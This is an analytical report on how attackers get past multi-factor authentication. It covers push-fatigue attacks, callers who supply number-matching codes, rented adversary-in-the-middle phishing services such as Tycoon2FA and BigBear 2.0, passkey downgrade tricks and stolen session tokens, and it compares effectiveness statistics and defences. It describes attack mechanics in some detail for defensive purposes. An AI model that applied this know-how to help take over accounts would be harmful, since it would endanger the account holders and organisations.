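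### Why responders see so many failures

The 99.22% risk reduction that Meyer and colleagues found is compatible with authentication abuse in 65% of Talos' cases because the two figures have different denominators. Meyer and colleagues divided the number of compromised accounts by the number of all accounts, most of which no intruder entered. Talos divides by the number of its own cases, and organizations rarely hire a responder to investigate an attack that failed at the sign-in page.

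Suppose attackers have the correct passwords for 1,000 accounts, 600 with MFA and 400 without, and attack them all equally. Suppose also that the password alone is enough to enter every account without MFA. The result then depends on how many attacks MFA stops:

| Attacks MFA stops | Protected accounts entered | Unprotected accounts entered | Protected share of compromised accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
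| 99% | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| 76% | 144 | 400 | 26% |

The first rate is close to the estimate by Meyer and colleagues. The other two are what Doerfler and colleagues measured against targeted attackers, for approval requests and text-message codes respectively. In general,

protected share = p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + 1 − p)

where p is the share of accounts with MFA and e is the share of attacks that MFA stops.

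In the last row, MFA stopped 456 of 600 attacks by people who already had the password. But an investigator sees only the 544 compromised accounts, more than a quarter of which had MFA.

Some statistics would make MFA look equally bad in every row. For one quarter around the start of 2025, Cisco reported that in 100% of ransomware incidents, accounts either had no MFA or had MFA that the attackers bypassed. Every compromised account in the example also fits that description, whether MFA stops 99% of attacks or none. Cisco's figure may show that all the ransomware incidents involved compromised accounts, but it doesn't measure how well MFA works.

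The share of compromised accounts that had MFA also depends on the share of all accounts that had it. If half of the compromised accounts had MFA, the formula gives an effectiveness of 33% when 60% of all accounts have MFA, but 89% when 90% do. Cisco Talos does not say what share of its clients' accounts had MFA.

#### Who calls a responder

The example assumes that every break-in is equally likely to be investigated, which is unlikely. Someone whose hijacked mailbox sends some spam may just reset the password, while a company with ransomware across its network will probably bring in outside help.

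Suppose MFA stops 99% of attacks, but a break-in to a protected account is ten times as likely to be investigated as one to an unprotected account, perhaps because only capable attackers get that far. The 6 protected accounts then count as much as 60 would, and protected accounts make up 13% of the investigated cases. MFA that stops only 90% of attacks would produce the same share if every break-in were equally likely to be investigated, so the responder can't distinguish the two situations using this data alone.

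Responders probably see unusually capable attackers. Text-message codes stopped every bot in the Google study, so anyone investigating only the successful attacks on accounts with those codes would see just phishers and targeted attackers. They would learn a lot about how those attackers get past the codes, but nothing about the bots that failed.

#### One account is enough

Responders also count organisations, while the two large studies count accounts. An organisation has many accounts, and an intruder may need only one. Meyer and colleagues estimated that 0.0079% of accounts with MFA were compromised over five months. If a company has 10,000 accounts, all with MFA, and each faces that average risk independently, the chance that intruders enter at least one is

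1 − (1 − 0.000079)^10,000 ≈ 55%

For a company with 1,000 accounts, the chance of at least one compromise is about 8%. This figure assumes that compromises are independent, but an intruder in one mailbox often uses it to attack colleagues, so compromises cluster in fewer companies and the true chance is probably lower. Still, a large company with MFA on all 10,000 of its accounts could keep 9,999 of them secure and be counted as a case of bypassed MFA in a responder's statistics.

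### What neither kind of data records

Some break-ins leave too little evidence to classify. Cisco Talos found inadequate logging in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Some systems kept security logs for only a few hours, and some intruders deleted logs stored on the device they had entered. In several cases, responders could not establish how the intruder got in. These gaps probably hide some routes, such as stolen session tokens, more than others. The case data also leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

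The largest gap in the data is what attackers do after they give up at the challenge. A provider's logs can show a correct password followed by an unanswered challenge, which Doerfler and colleagues counted as an attack prevented. But the logs don't show whether the attacker abandoned the company, tried a colleague who had never enrolled, or started looking for an unpatched server. If the attacker then got in through the server, the provider would still count a success for MFA, and the responder would record an exploited software flaw. Neither kind of data includes attackers who saw that a company used MFA and never tried to sign in.

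Better MFA may have pushed some attackers, possibly many, towards software flaws. Attackers began by exploiting a flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon analysed, up from 20% a year earlier, and the share of Beazley Security's ransomware cases that began this way doubled to 28% in the third quarter of 2026. But attackers also had many more flaws to choose from, since the number published that quarter rose by nearly 80%, to about 37,000.

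## Wearing users down with approval requests

Attackers who sign in with a correct password still need to get past the second factor. If that factor is an approval request that needs only a tap, they can try push fatigue, also called MFA fatigue or prompt bombing.

A tap on "approve" proves that someone holding the registered phone pressed a button, but not that this person began the sign-in. The basic message looks the same whether the request came from the owner's laptop or a stranger's. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), a post by Microsoft's then director of identity security, puts approvals by phone call and text message in the same category, along with approvals that require a PIN. A PIN gives better evidence of who is holding the phone but doesn't show who is trying to sign in.

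### What the attack requires

The attacker normally needs a valid password, because the password check comes first. As Weinert points out, a series of unexpected requests therefore means that someone else has the password, and changing the password stops the requests. However, some companies let employees sign in with an approval request instead of a password, and password-reset pages can trigger requests too, so an attacker may need only a username.

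The attack also works only if the provider lets the attacker trigger several requests and the user eventually accepts one. She might do so by accident, to silence her phone, or because someone has persuaded her by message or call.

The attacker doesn't need a fake website, control of the victim's phone number or malware on her phone. A fixed script can submit the password, wait and try again. Persuading the victim to approve a request is harder to script, and at least one of the two best-known cases involved a lot of persuasion.

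### Uber and Cisco in 2022

In September 2022, an attacker got into an Uber contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which initially kept the attacker out, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and gained elevated access to tools including Slack and Google's G Suite.

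InfoQ (2022) reports that the attacker posed as Uber's IT staff. This detail seems to come from the attacker, by way of a security researcher, and Uber's account of the incident mentions no message or call to the contractor. If the attacker did pose as IT staff, the contractor may have accepted the login request because a colleague seemed to be asking, and not just out of weariness.

In May 2022, Cisco discovered an intrusion into its systems in which the attacker had contacted an employee directly (Cisco Talos, 2022). The attacker had taken over the employee's personal Google account, to which the employee's browser had copied a saved Cisco password. The attacker then sent many approval requests and also telephoned. The employee reported several calls over several days from people who spoke English in various accents and claimed to work for support organisations the employee trusted.

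The employee eventually accepted a request, which let the attacker into Cisco's private network. The attacker then registered several new devices for MFA on the account and no longer needed the employee to approve anything.

Cisco Talos does not say whether the employee accepted a request during a call, so it's hard to separate the effect of the calls from that of the requests. But the attacker presumably wouldn't have spent days calling if the requests alone had been working.

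### How often users approve

Microsoft's best-known figure is that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Weinert attributes it to Microsoft's studies but doesn't say how many users they covered, when they took place or whether the requests came from real attackers. The figure also covers only the first request, so it doesn't show whether repeated requests lead more users to approve.

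Even 1% is useful to an attacker with many passwords. If someone has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

This assumes that the employees decide independently and that the 1% figure applies to them.

Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* describes 15,000 attacks that used approval requests against business customers of Duo, Cisco's MFA product, between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them, or about 750, and ignored or reported most of the others.

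The two figures are surprisingly consistent. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, an attack with five requests would succeed 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9% of the time. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different products and years. Cisco Talos doesn't explain how Duo recognised an attack. If Duo missed some accepted requests because the sign-ins looked ordinary, the true rate is higher.

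"Fatigue" may be the wrong word for many of these approvals. Most of the Duo users who accepted an attacker's request had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the US, attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many employees are signing in and expect a request. Many of those who accepted may have mistaken the attacker's request for one prompted by their own login.

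Cisco Talos infers that attackers usually send a user a few requests and then move on to someone else. If so, most acceptances will come within the first few requests even if long bombardments work. Judging whether they work would require the acceptance rate among users who received 20 or more requests, which Cisco Talos doesn't give.

The two large studies of MFA give a similar range. The figure is about 1% for Microsoft's app and for the phishers in Google's study, and about 10% for the targeted attackers in Google's study, who put more work into each victim.

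### What each defence removes

Providers and companies have several defences against push fatigue, and each interferes with a different step:

| Defence | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Requiring a new password after a suspicious attempt | The valid password |
| Limiting the number of requests | The opportunity to keep asking |
| Withholding unusual requests | The notification on the user's phone |
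| Showing the application and location | The user's ignorance of where the request came from |
| Number matching | Approval by a user who doesn't know the number on the sign-in page |

According to Weinert, if a sign-in looks risky, perhaps because of an unfamiliar location, and nobody approves it, Microsoft raises its estimate of the risk to that user. It can then require a new password at the next sign-in. This doesn't help if the attacker's sign-in looks ordinary or the user accepts the first request. Defenders can also look for the attack in their logs, since it produces a lot of activity there, as Okta's *Everything is Yes* notes.

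TechPlugged's *Microsoft unveils new 2FA security feature that's less annoying* suggests capping the number of approval requests and alerting administrators or locking the account when someone exceeds the cap. There is a little evidence that limits deter attackers. Cisco Talos reports that universities were poor targets for "MFA spray" attacks in 2025, partly because of their lockouts and limits on login attempts.

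But the Duo data suggest that a cap would have to be very low. A cap of five would have prevented few of the acceptances, because most came within the first five requests. A cap of one or two would prevent more, but it would inconvenience employees who miss a notification. If the provider locks the account when the cap is reached, anyone with the password can lock out its owner.

Adding details about the sign-in to an approval request gives the user a reason to refuse it. Microsoft's version shows the application and the device's location, based on its network address. An employee in Leeds who sees a request from another continent should know that something is wrong. But this fails if she doesn't read the message, or if the attacker uses a connection near her. Microsoft lists imitating a user's location among the techniques attackers have adopted as other defences have improved.

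Number matching relies less on a user's attention because it requires them to type a two-digit number from the sign-in page into their phone. If a request arrives for a sign-in they didn't start, they have no number to type. If they guess one to make the requests stop, they have about a one in a hundred chance of being right.

Weinert reports that number matching and added context "eliminated" push fatigue attacks in studies with live customers. This presumably means successful attacks, since an attacker with the password can still trigger requests. The post doesn't give the number of customers who took part or how much each feature contributed.

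Microsoft has since relaxed the rule for users who sign in on the same phone that runs the Authenticator app, because the notification can cover the number they are supposed to enter. Microsoft (2025) announced that from autumn 2025 these users would only have to tap "yes" or "no". Sign-ins from any other device still require the number, so the change shouldn't help an attacker on another device unless they can make the sign-in appear to come from the victim's phone.

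### When the attacker supplies the number

Number matching fails if the attacker tells the victim which number to enter. Weinert recognises that an attacker could send the number through another channel, and says that the user shouldn't accept it. The defence then depends on the judgement of the user, who may believe she is talking to her own IT department.

Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes how a caller can get past number matching. The caller claims to be from IT support and sends an employee to a fake sign-in page, where she enters her password. The caller enters it on the real page, which displays a number and sends an approval request to her phone. The caller then tells her the number, and she types it in. The provider has now received the correct password, and the correct number from her phone, so it signs the caller in.

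Entering the correct number proves that the person holding the phone knows what the sign-in page displays, but she may not be looking at that page herself. A relaying site exploits the same gap without a call by copying the number from the genuine page to the false one.

Criminals rent out software that lets a caller change the false page during the call. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a kit in which the victim's page checks for new instructions every second, so the operator can match whatever the genuine site asks for, including a text-message code, an app code or number matching. Okta recommends passkeys or its own phishing-resistant product, FastPass. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound, because a passkey gives the user no number to pass on and won't work on the false site.

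Number matching still makes the attack harder, because sending requests is no longer enough. Someone, or perhaps an AI voice, has to talk to the victim or get her to a fake page.

### Before and after May 2023

Microsoft began enabling number matching for all Authenticator push notifications on 8 May 2023, according to its *How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*. Until then it was optional, and almost 10,000 companies were using it by September 2022. In IT Brew's *Lack of MFA adoption from Microsoft users raises concerns over security* (2023), Lance Spitzner, a director at the security training organisation SANS Institute, said Microsoft had made approval "too simple".

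Microsoft counted about 6,000 push fatigue attempts a day, or about 180,000 a month, between July 2022 and June 2023. Almost all of that period was before the change. Yet IT Brew reports only tens of thousands of attacks of all kinds a month on Microsoft users with MFA. Both figures can be right if one attack includes several attempts.

Attackers continued to trigger requests after the change. Later in 2023, Microsoft began withholding notifications for unusual sign-ins, partly because attackers could still use them to annoy users or as a pretext for social engineering. CentrumXP's *Microsoft Authenticator blokuje podejrzane powiadomienia MFA* quotes Weinert as saying that the app had withheld more than 6 million notifications, the vast majority triggered by attackers.

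Attempts may have become rarer by 2025. Applying the 0.0033% share for "attacks on MFA" in Microsoft's 2025 chart to the company's 38 million daily risk detections gives about 1,250 attacks a day, roughly a fifth of the earlier figure for push fatigue. The comparison is rough because the chart doesn't define the category. The best test of number matching would be the share of these attacks that succeed, which Microsoft doesn't publish.

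Microsoft's change did not apply to other companies' products. Over 5,000 more customers voluntarily adopted Duo's similar feature, Verified Push, in 2023, according to Duo's *5 critical security callouts*. The 5% acceptance rate in the Duo data is therefore not evidence that number matching failed, even though nearly all of the data comes from after Microsoft's change.

Incident responders still saw plenty of push fatigue in 2024. In the first quarter, the underlying cause of 25% of the cases Cisco Talos handled was users accepting fraudulent requests. For all of 2024, Cisco Talos' *Identity-based threats* (2025) reports that repeated approval requests made up 22% of attacks on MFA, second to password spraying at 53%. Successful push fatigue accounted for 16% of the MFA weaknesses in Talos' cases, compared with 24% for accounts that had never enrolled. The figures don't separate Microsoft's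 customers from others, so they can't show how well the 2023 change worked.

More recent figures are harder to find. According to DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report put prompt bombing at 14% of social engineering incidents, compared with 57% for phishing and 30% for pretexting. Most of those incidents date from 2024. The social engineering discussion in the next edition, *2026 DBIR* (2026), concentrates on phone calls, text messages and fake help-desk chats, and doesn't cover prompt bombing.

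Verizon also reports that simulated attacks by phone or text message fooled a median of about 2% of employees, compared with 1.4% for email, though the 2% figure comes from only 35 campaigns. Attackers still use push fatigue, which Cisco Talos listed among the methods in its cases from the second quarter of 2026. But when users must enter a number to approve a login, an attacker has good reason to call them.

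## Phishing sites that relay the login in real time

A caller can talk only one employee at a time through a sign-in, but a website can take many people through it at once. In adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) phishing, the victim signs in on a fake site that relays her answers to the real service and the service's prompts back to her. Older phishing sites recorded only the password, so a second factor usually stopped the attacker, but a relaying site gets the victim to complete that step too.

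### One login, two connections

Suppose a company's real sign-in page is at login.example.com, and an employee follows a link to a false one at login.example.net. The login then goes like this:

1. The false site shows her what looks like her company's sign-in page.
2. She types her username and password, and the false site submits them to the real identity provider.
3. The provider finds the password correct and issues its usual challenge.
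4. The false site shows her the same challenge, including any number she has to enter on her phone.
5. She types a code into the false site, which passes it on, or she approves the request on her phone.
6. The provider accepts her answer and sends a session token to the browser that asked to sign in. As far as the provider can tell, that is the false site.
7. The false site keeps the token and may send her on to a genuine page, so that nothing seems wrong.

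Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes essentially this sequence in Tycoon2FA, a service that rents relaying sites to criminals. Some sites pass the provider's own page through to the victim. Others show a copy of the page and sign in to the real service in the background, as Cisco Talos' *New phishing-as-a-service tool "Greatness" already seen in the wild* describes. In both cases, the provider issues a token to the attacker's side.

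The employee sees a familiar page and a padlock in the address bar. The padlock shows only that her connection to the false site, login.example.net, is encrypted. That site has a second encrypted connection to the provider. The address may be the only visible sign of trouble.

The provider receives a correct password and a correct second factor from the relay's network address. The location of that address can also look right. Aggarwal's *Tracking BigBear 2.0 Evilginx2 Phishing Campaign* reports that BigBear 2.0, another rented service, connects to Microsoft through home internet addresses in the victim's country. An employee who sees that location in an approval request would have little reason to refuse.

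A one-time code doesn't stop this attack, because the code is still valid when the user types it into the phishing site, and the relay needs only a moment to pass it to the real one. Number matching doesn't stop it either, because the relay can show the user the number just as quickly.

Push fatigue requires a stolen password, but in this attack the victim enters her password on the phishing site. The attacker needs a web address, a server and some way to bring her there. She must also be present for the whole login, because she has to supply the second factor. Microsoft notes that once the attacker has the token, the service doesn't require MFA again.

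### What a customer gets for $350 a month

Free software for relaying logins has existed for years. Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) describes a campaign that used one such toolkit and had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. Attackers using this software had to set it up themselves, register web addresses and replace any that defenders blocked. Rented services do most of this for the customer.

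The Tycoon2FA service appeared in August 2023. Prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft. Customers got a control panel that provided ready-made sign-in pages, email attachments and hosting, and showed which victims had signed in. The service did not send the emails, so many customers sent them using cheap virtual machines from a separate provider, RedVDS.

| Task | Who or what does it |
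|---|---|
| Choosing targets and sending messages | The customer, often with other rented services |
| Hosting the false site and changing its address | The service, largely automatically |
| Keeping out security scanners | The service, automatically |
| Entering the password and passing the second factor | The victim |
| Relaying the login and keeping the token | The service, automatically |
| First use of the token | The service, automatically in at least two cases |
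| Reading mail, committing fraud or selling access | The customer |

The two cases in the sixth row are Tycoon2FA and BigBear 2.0. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that Tycoon2FA automatically signs in to the victim's account after capturing her login. Aggarwal found that BigBear's software can also use captured tokens in bulk and renew them to extend access. The attacker doesn't have to do anything between the victim's click and the first session in her account.

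Much of the automation helps the sites evade automated defenses. Tycoon2FA's phishing sites often kept a web address for only one to three days. They also required visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, which blocks the scanners that security companies use to inspect links. Visitors who looked suspicious saw harmless decoy pages instead, which CrowdStrike reports the operators typically make with generative AI.

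SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Tycoon2FA's operator refused to sell access directly to Microsoft's investigators and required a trusted intermediary. Tycoon2FA's competitors include VoidProxy, which Okta has observed relaying logins to Microsoft and Google accounts since January 2025.

### How far Tycoon2FA recovered

On 4 March 2026, Europol announced an operation against Tycoon2FA by police in six countries, together with Microsoft and other companies. They seized 330 web domains. CrowdStrike had seen no report of action against the people who ran the service.

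By mid-2025, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month, according to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026). The 62% can't be a share of all phishing email and presumably refers to a narrower category, which Microsoft doesn't define. If 30 million emails were 62% of the total, the total would be about 48 million a month, but Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* counts 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 2.8 billion a month.

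Microsoft and CrowdStrike disagree about how far Tycoon2FA recovered after the seizure. Microsoft describes a "partial recovery", reporting that messages leading to Tycoon2FA fell 15% in March and that victims were much less able to reach a working phishing site. CrowdStrike saw activity drop to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then return to its earlier level, with no material decline in successful account compromises.

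A drop of 15% sounds small, and the months before it make it hard to interpret. Microsoft reports a fall of 54% in January and a rise of 44% in February. If December's volume is 100, then

January: 100 × 0.46 = 46

February: 46 × 1.44 ≈ 66

March: 66 × 0.85 ≈ 56

March therefore had more messages than January, when nobody had yet seized the domains. But almost a third of March's messages arrived in three days early in the month. The other 28 days had about 57% (0.67 × 0.85) of the volume of February, which also had 28 days, so the fall for most of March was closer to 43%.

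The companies also measure different things. Microsoft counts messages across its email customers, while CrowdStrike counts incidents among the clients it protects, and it handled only about 30 suspected cases between 4 and 6 March. CrowdStrike's "pre-disruption" level refers to early 2026, when Microsoft's count was already well below December's, so activity could have returned to that level and still been far below its peak. Each company also has a reason to prefer its own version, since Microsoft helped lead the operation and CrowdStrike sells protection against the phishing that continued afterward.

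It is less clear whether the operation reduced AiTM phishing as a whole. At the end of 2025, Tycoon2FA hosted more than three-quarters of the phishing sites that Microsoft found behind CAPTCHAs. By March its share had fallen to 41%, but the number of phishing attacks using CAPTCHAs more than doubled that month to 11.9 million, the highest in a year. Tycoon2FA probably grew partly because of earlier action against its competitors. After the takedown, the security company Elastic still described Tycoon2FA as the most prolific service of its kind.

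### Organisations targeted and accounts taken

From 14 to 16 April 2026, a campaign sent employees emails about supposed breaches of their company's code of conduct. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) reports more than 35,000 targeted users at over 13,000 organisations in 26 countries, with 92% of the targets in the United States. A user had to open an attachment, follow a link and pass two CAPTCHAs before reaching the relayed sign-in. Microsoft doesn't say how many people got that far or how many accounts the attackers took.

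Mirage2FA is a rented phishing service that the security company Fortra named in *Mirage2FA Microsoft 365 Phishing Kit and MFA Bypass Risk*. The original research, ANY.RUN's *Mirage2FA Hijacks Companies' Microsoft 365 Sessions* (2026), reports 4,532 "potentially compromised" email addresses and links the service to the email domains of 3,518 organisations. Capstone Technologies Group's *Mirage2FA Abuses Microsoft 365 Login Flows at 4,500 US and EU Companies*, which credits The Hacker News, instead gives 4,532 as the number of organisations the service reached.

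The figure of 4,532 is a count of victims, because ANY.RUN reports 2,885 victims in the United States as 63.7% of the total, which is correct only if the total is 4,532. ANY.RUN's headline figure of over 4,000 victims in the US alone is also wrong.

The 4,532 addresses are 48% of the 9,426 that ANY.RUN lists as targeted. This is hard to believe as a success rate for phishing emails, since simulated ones fooled a median of 1.4% of employees in Verizon's data. Perhaps ANY.RUN's data mostly include people who had already reached the phishing site. ANY.RUN describes all its figures as estimates of potential impact and has not independently confirmed the compromises.

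The BigBear 2.0 figures come from better evidence, because researchers at the security company CloudSEK got into the service's control panel. Aggarwal, who wrote up the research, reports 461 targeted organisations and 5,137 records. Only 474 records, or 9.2%, were complete sign-ins in which the relay had got past MFA. The panel also held 1,032 passwords and 4,148 session cookies. The cookie count is a poor guide to the number of accounts, because one visit can produce several cookies, some before the user has signed in.

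Press reports say that BigBear compromised 258 organisations, but they differ on what counts as compromised. Abdullahi (2026), in *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Firms*, says that the service bypassed MFA at all of them. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 users hit by two major threat campaigns* says that each had at least one set of credentials compromised, and attributes the number to comments CloudSEK made to the news site BleepingComputer. A stolen password would meet TechRadar's definition even if MFA kept the attacker out. The 474 complete sign-ins could cover 258 organisations, so Abdullahi's stricter claim is possible. Aggarwal's write-up doesn't include the figure of 258.

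| Campaign or service | Organisations targeted | Best available count of victims |
|---|---|---|
| "Code of conduct" emails, April 2026 | more than 13,000 | none published |
| Mirage2FA, 2024–2026 | 3,518 email domains | 4,532 addresses, potentially |
| BigBear 2.0, 2026 | 461 | 474 complete sign-ins |
| Tycoon2FA, since 2023 | more than 500,000 a month | about 96,000 |

The last row shows how far the two kinds of count can differ. Microsoft estimates that Tycoon2FA had 96,000 distinct victims in about two and a half years, or roughly 3,000 a month, while messages from its customers were reaching half a million organisations a month. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a success rate, because many messages never reach an inbox and the victim count includes only people investigators could identify. But the number of break-ins each month was still far below 500,000.

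### When a person runs the relay

Some criminals still relay logins by hand. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) covers research by Oleg Zaytsev and Ofek Ronen of the browser company Island into a platform that imitated advertising tools for AI products. One of its sites appeared in September 2026, just over a week after Meta launched the AI agent that the site pretended to serve.

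A visitor who tried to connect an advertising account saw a sign-in window for Google, Meta, TikTok or Okta. When she entered her password, the attacker tried it on the real service. A human operator watched her progress and chose which challenge her page showed next, such as a text-message code or number matching. The operator could also reject a code and ask for another, or keep her waiting.

Relaying logins by hand takes far more labour than using Tycoon2FA, because someone has to attend to each victim during sign-in. An authenticator code lasts a minute or less, so the operator has to respond quickly. The advantage is probably that a person can adapt when a provider changes its sign-in page or asks an unexpected question, either of which may cause an automatic relay to fail. The operator can read the question and pick a suitable screen to show the victim. Advertising accounts may also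 be valuable enough to justify the effort, since whoever controls one may be able to spend its owner's money.

The phishing site drew a fake sign-in window inside the real browser window, with an address bar showing a genuine Google or Okta address. An employee who had learned to check the address before typing her password could check this one and find it correct. The phishing site's own address was still at the top of the real browser window. Passkeys and security keys rely on the address the browser has loaded instead of the user's reading of it.

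### Why a passkey fails on the wrong site

When the employee creates a passkey at her company's real site, her device stores the private key together with the site's domain, example.com. Hardware security keys that follow the same standard, called WebAuthn, work in the same way. Signing in takes four steps:

1. **The challenge.** The provider sends a fresh random number and asks for a passkey belonging to example.com.
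2. **The browser's record.** The browser checks that the open page belongs to example.com. It then writes a short record containing the random number and the page's actual address. The page can't choose what address the browser writes.
3. **The signature.** The employee enters her PIN or scans her fingerprint, and her device signs the record with the private key.
4. **The server's check.** The provider checks that the record contains the number it has just sent and its own address, and uses the public key to check the signature.

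The signature has this form:

signature = Sign(private key, D ‖ H(record))

H is a hash function, which turns the record into a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the record. D is data from the device, including a hash of the passkey's domain, and ‖ means that the device joins D and the record's hash before signing them.

Now suppose the employee is on login.example.net. The relay starts a sign-in at the real site and receives the random number, which it needs her device to sign. If it passes the request on unchanged, it asks her browser for the example.com passkey. The browser refuses because a page on example.net isn't allowed to use that passkey, so the device signs nothing and the relay has no signature to send to the real site.

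The relay could instead rewrite the request to ask for a passkey for example.net. The browser would allow that, but the employee has no such passkey. Even if she had created one on the false site, that passkey would have a different private key, so its signature would not match the public key the provider holds.

Even if the browser's check failed and the device signed with the right key, the provider would reject the record because it would contain the address login.example.net. If the relay changed the address, the hash would change too, and the signature would no longer be valid. The relay can't make a new signature because the private key never leaves the employee's device or, for a synced passkey, her own devices and cloud account.

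The false site could therefore convince the employee completely, and she still couldn't sign in to it with her passkey.

This protection covers only the sign-in. If malware on her laptop later copies the session token, the attacker can use her session no matter how she signed in. The browser's check also allows pages on subdomains of example.com, so an attacker who took over one of the company's forgotten subdomains would get past it. The provider can still reject that sign-in by accepting only sign-ins from the exact address of its own login page.

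### Evidence from companies that use security keys

Too few phishers encountered security keys in the Google study to settle how well the keys work, but companies that require them provide some more evidence. Google said in 2018 that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Google was reporting on itself and could count only the cases it knew about, but an organisation that size would normally expect some successful phishing in a year and a half.

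In July 2022, attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three of them entered their passwords on a false sign-in page. The page was also designed to ask for a one-time code, but Cloudflare required security keys, so the attackers could not sign in with any of the passwords. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against another technology company, Twilio. One case can't give a success rate, but the security keys fairly clearly stopped this attack, since the attackers already had the passwords.

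The criminals' own software is indirect evidence too. Microsoft lists text-message codes, one-time passcodes and push notifications among the methods that Tycoon2FA could bypass, and recommends passkeys and security keys against it. BigBear's operator added code to stop victims from using passkeys, which would be unnecessary if the service could relay them.

### The weaker method left available

BigBear passes the provider's login page through a false site, which lets it add code that makes the victim's browser appear unable to use passkeys. The real provider then offers another method, such as a text-message code, and the relay captures the session as usual. ThaiCERT's *BigBear 2.0 Phishing Service Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA to Impersonate Account Access* describes this as avoiding passkeys instead of breaking them.

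The employee's passkey worked as designed, but the attacker still got into her mailbox. An account that accepts either a passkey or a text-message code is only as secure as the code, and NIST's level 2 allows this arrangement.

The provider could flag a request for a weaker login method from someone who always uses a passkey, but employees also make such requests legitimately when they borrow an old laptop or leave their security key at home. A browser that can't use passkeys looks the same to the provider as one that BigBear has interfered with. Always allowing the weaker method would let the relay succeed, while always refusing it would lock out some legitimate employees.

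Companies can prevent this by refusing every weaker method. BigBear's code would then only stop the victim from signing in on the false site, which does no harm. Microsoft recommends this rule for administrators and for anyone accessing critical applications. Its advice after the April campaign was less strict. For accounts that still have passwords, it recommended MFA through an authenticator app, even though the attack it had just described gets past codes and approvals from such apps.

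A company that can't yet require passkeys everywhere can restrict sign-ins to devices it manages. ThaiCERT recommends this in addition to phishing-resistant methods. It addresses a different weakness, because a relay is not a managed device. Aggarwal reports that BigBear's sign-ins avoid device checks by appearing as new browser sessions, which presumably works only where the company allows unknown browsers.

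Requiring passkeys also makes the process for issuing them more important. An employee who loses her only passkey needs a replacement, and an attacker who can obtain one in her name doesn't need to relay her login. Attackers have already begun using passkeys as a pretext to deceive employees, as Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*.

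## Stolen session tokens and device-code sign-ins

Someone with a stolen session cookie doesn't need to phish the user, get past MFA or defeat a passkey, as Helme points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026). Attackers can capture session tokens through relaying sites, copy them from people's devices with malware, or persuade a victim to authorise a new one.

### Why a token outlives the sign-in

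Most session tokens are bearer tokens, meaning the service checks that the token is genuine and still valid, but not who is presenting it. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) explains that nothing in the request proves which device the session cookie came from, so a copy works until the cookie expires, which can take weeks.

When an employee reads her mail in a browser, the browser stores a cookie that keeps her signed in. A mail app typically has an access token, which it sends to the mail service, and a refresh token, which it exchanges with the identity provider for new access tokens. An access token often lasts about an hour, and a refresh token often lasts weeks or months. The provider can therefore recheck her access about every hour without asking her to sign in again.

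| Token | Expiry | Password change | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser cookie | Ends access after hours or weeks | Ends access at some services only | Ends access once the service checks |
| Access token | Ends access after about an hour | Often has no immediate effect | Often has no immediate effect |
| Refresh token | Stops new access tokens after weeks or months | Stops new access tokens at some providers only | Stops new access tokens |

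Changing the password may not lock out an intruder who has a stolen token, because the token doesn't contain the password. Revocation can be slow because many services validate an access token themselves, without checking whether the provider has revoked it. Microsoft warns that revoking a user's sessions often cancels only the refresh tokens and leaves existing access tokens working for up to an hour. It found that intruders often used this time, and recommends temporarily disabling the account as well.

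### Malware and the market for logs

Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, cookies and other data from a device and sends them to an attacker. The data from one infected device is called a log. Google researchers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that the malware can take the cookies already in the browser or wait for the user to sign in to more accounts. Sophisticated malware can read the same files and memory that the browser uses, so the researchers conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent the theft.

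Victims usually install the malware themselves. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) analysed 53,896 logs from June to August 2025 to find out what victims thought they were downloading. Ten products accounted for 34% of infections. The most common was KMS, a name associated with tools for activating Microsoft software without paying, followed by the game Grand Theft Auto. The instructions often told people to turn off their security software first.

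An attacker who wants a token doesn't have to infect a device, because other criminals sell logs. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) studied Genesis Market, which sold access to malware victims' accounts and supplied a browser for entering them. The median price was $5, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $20. Criminals also share stolen data on Telegram. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 690 posts there and found that about 12% offered session cookies, while the rest offered usernames and passwords. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not open the files, so the percentages are based on what the posts advertised.

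Several security companies collect these logs and publish totals for 2025:

| Company | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SpyCloud | Infections | 13.2 million |
| SpyCloud | Stolen cookies | 8.6 billion |
| Recorded Future | Stolen credentials with active session cookies | 276 million |
| Flare | Logs with both a company credential and a company session cookie | 1.17 million |

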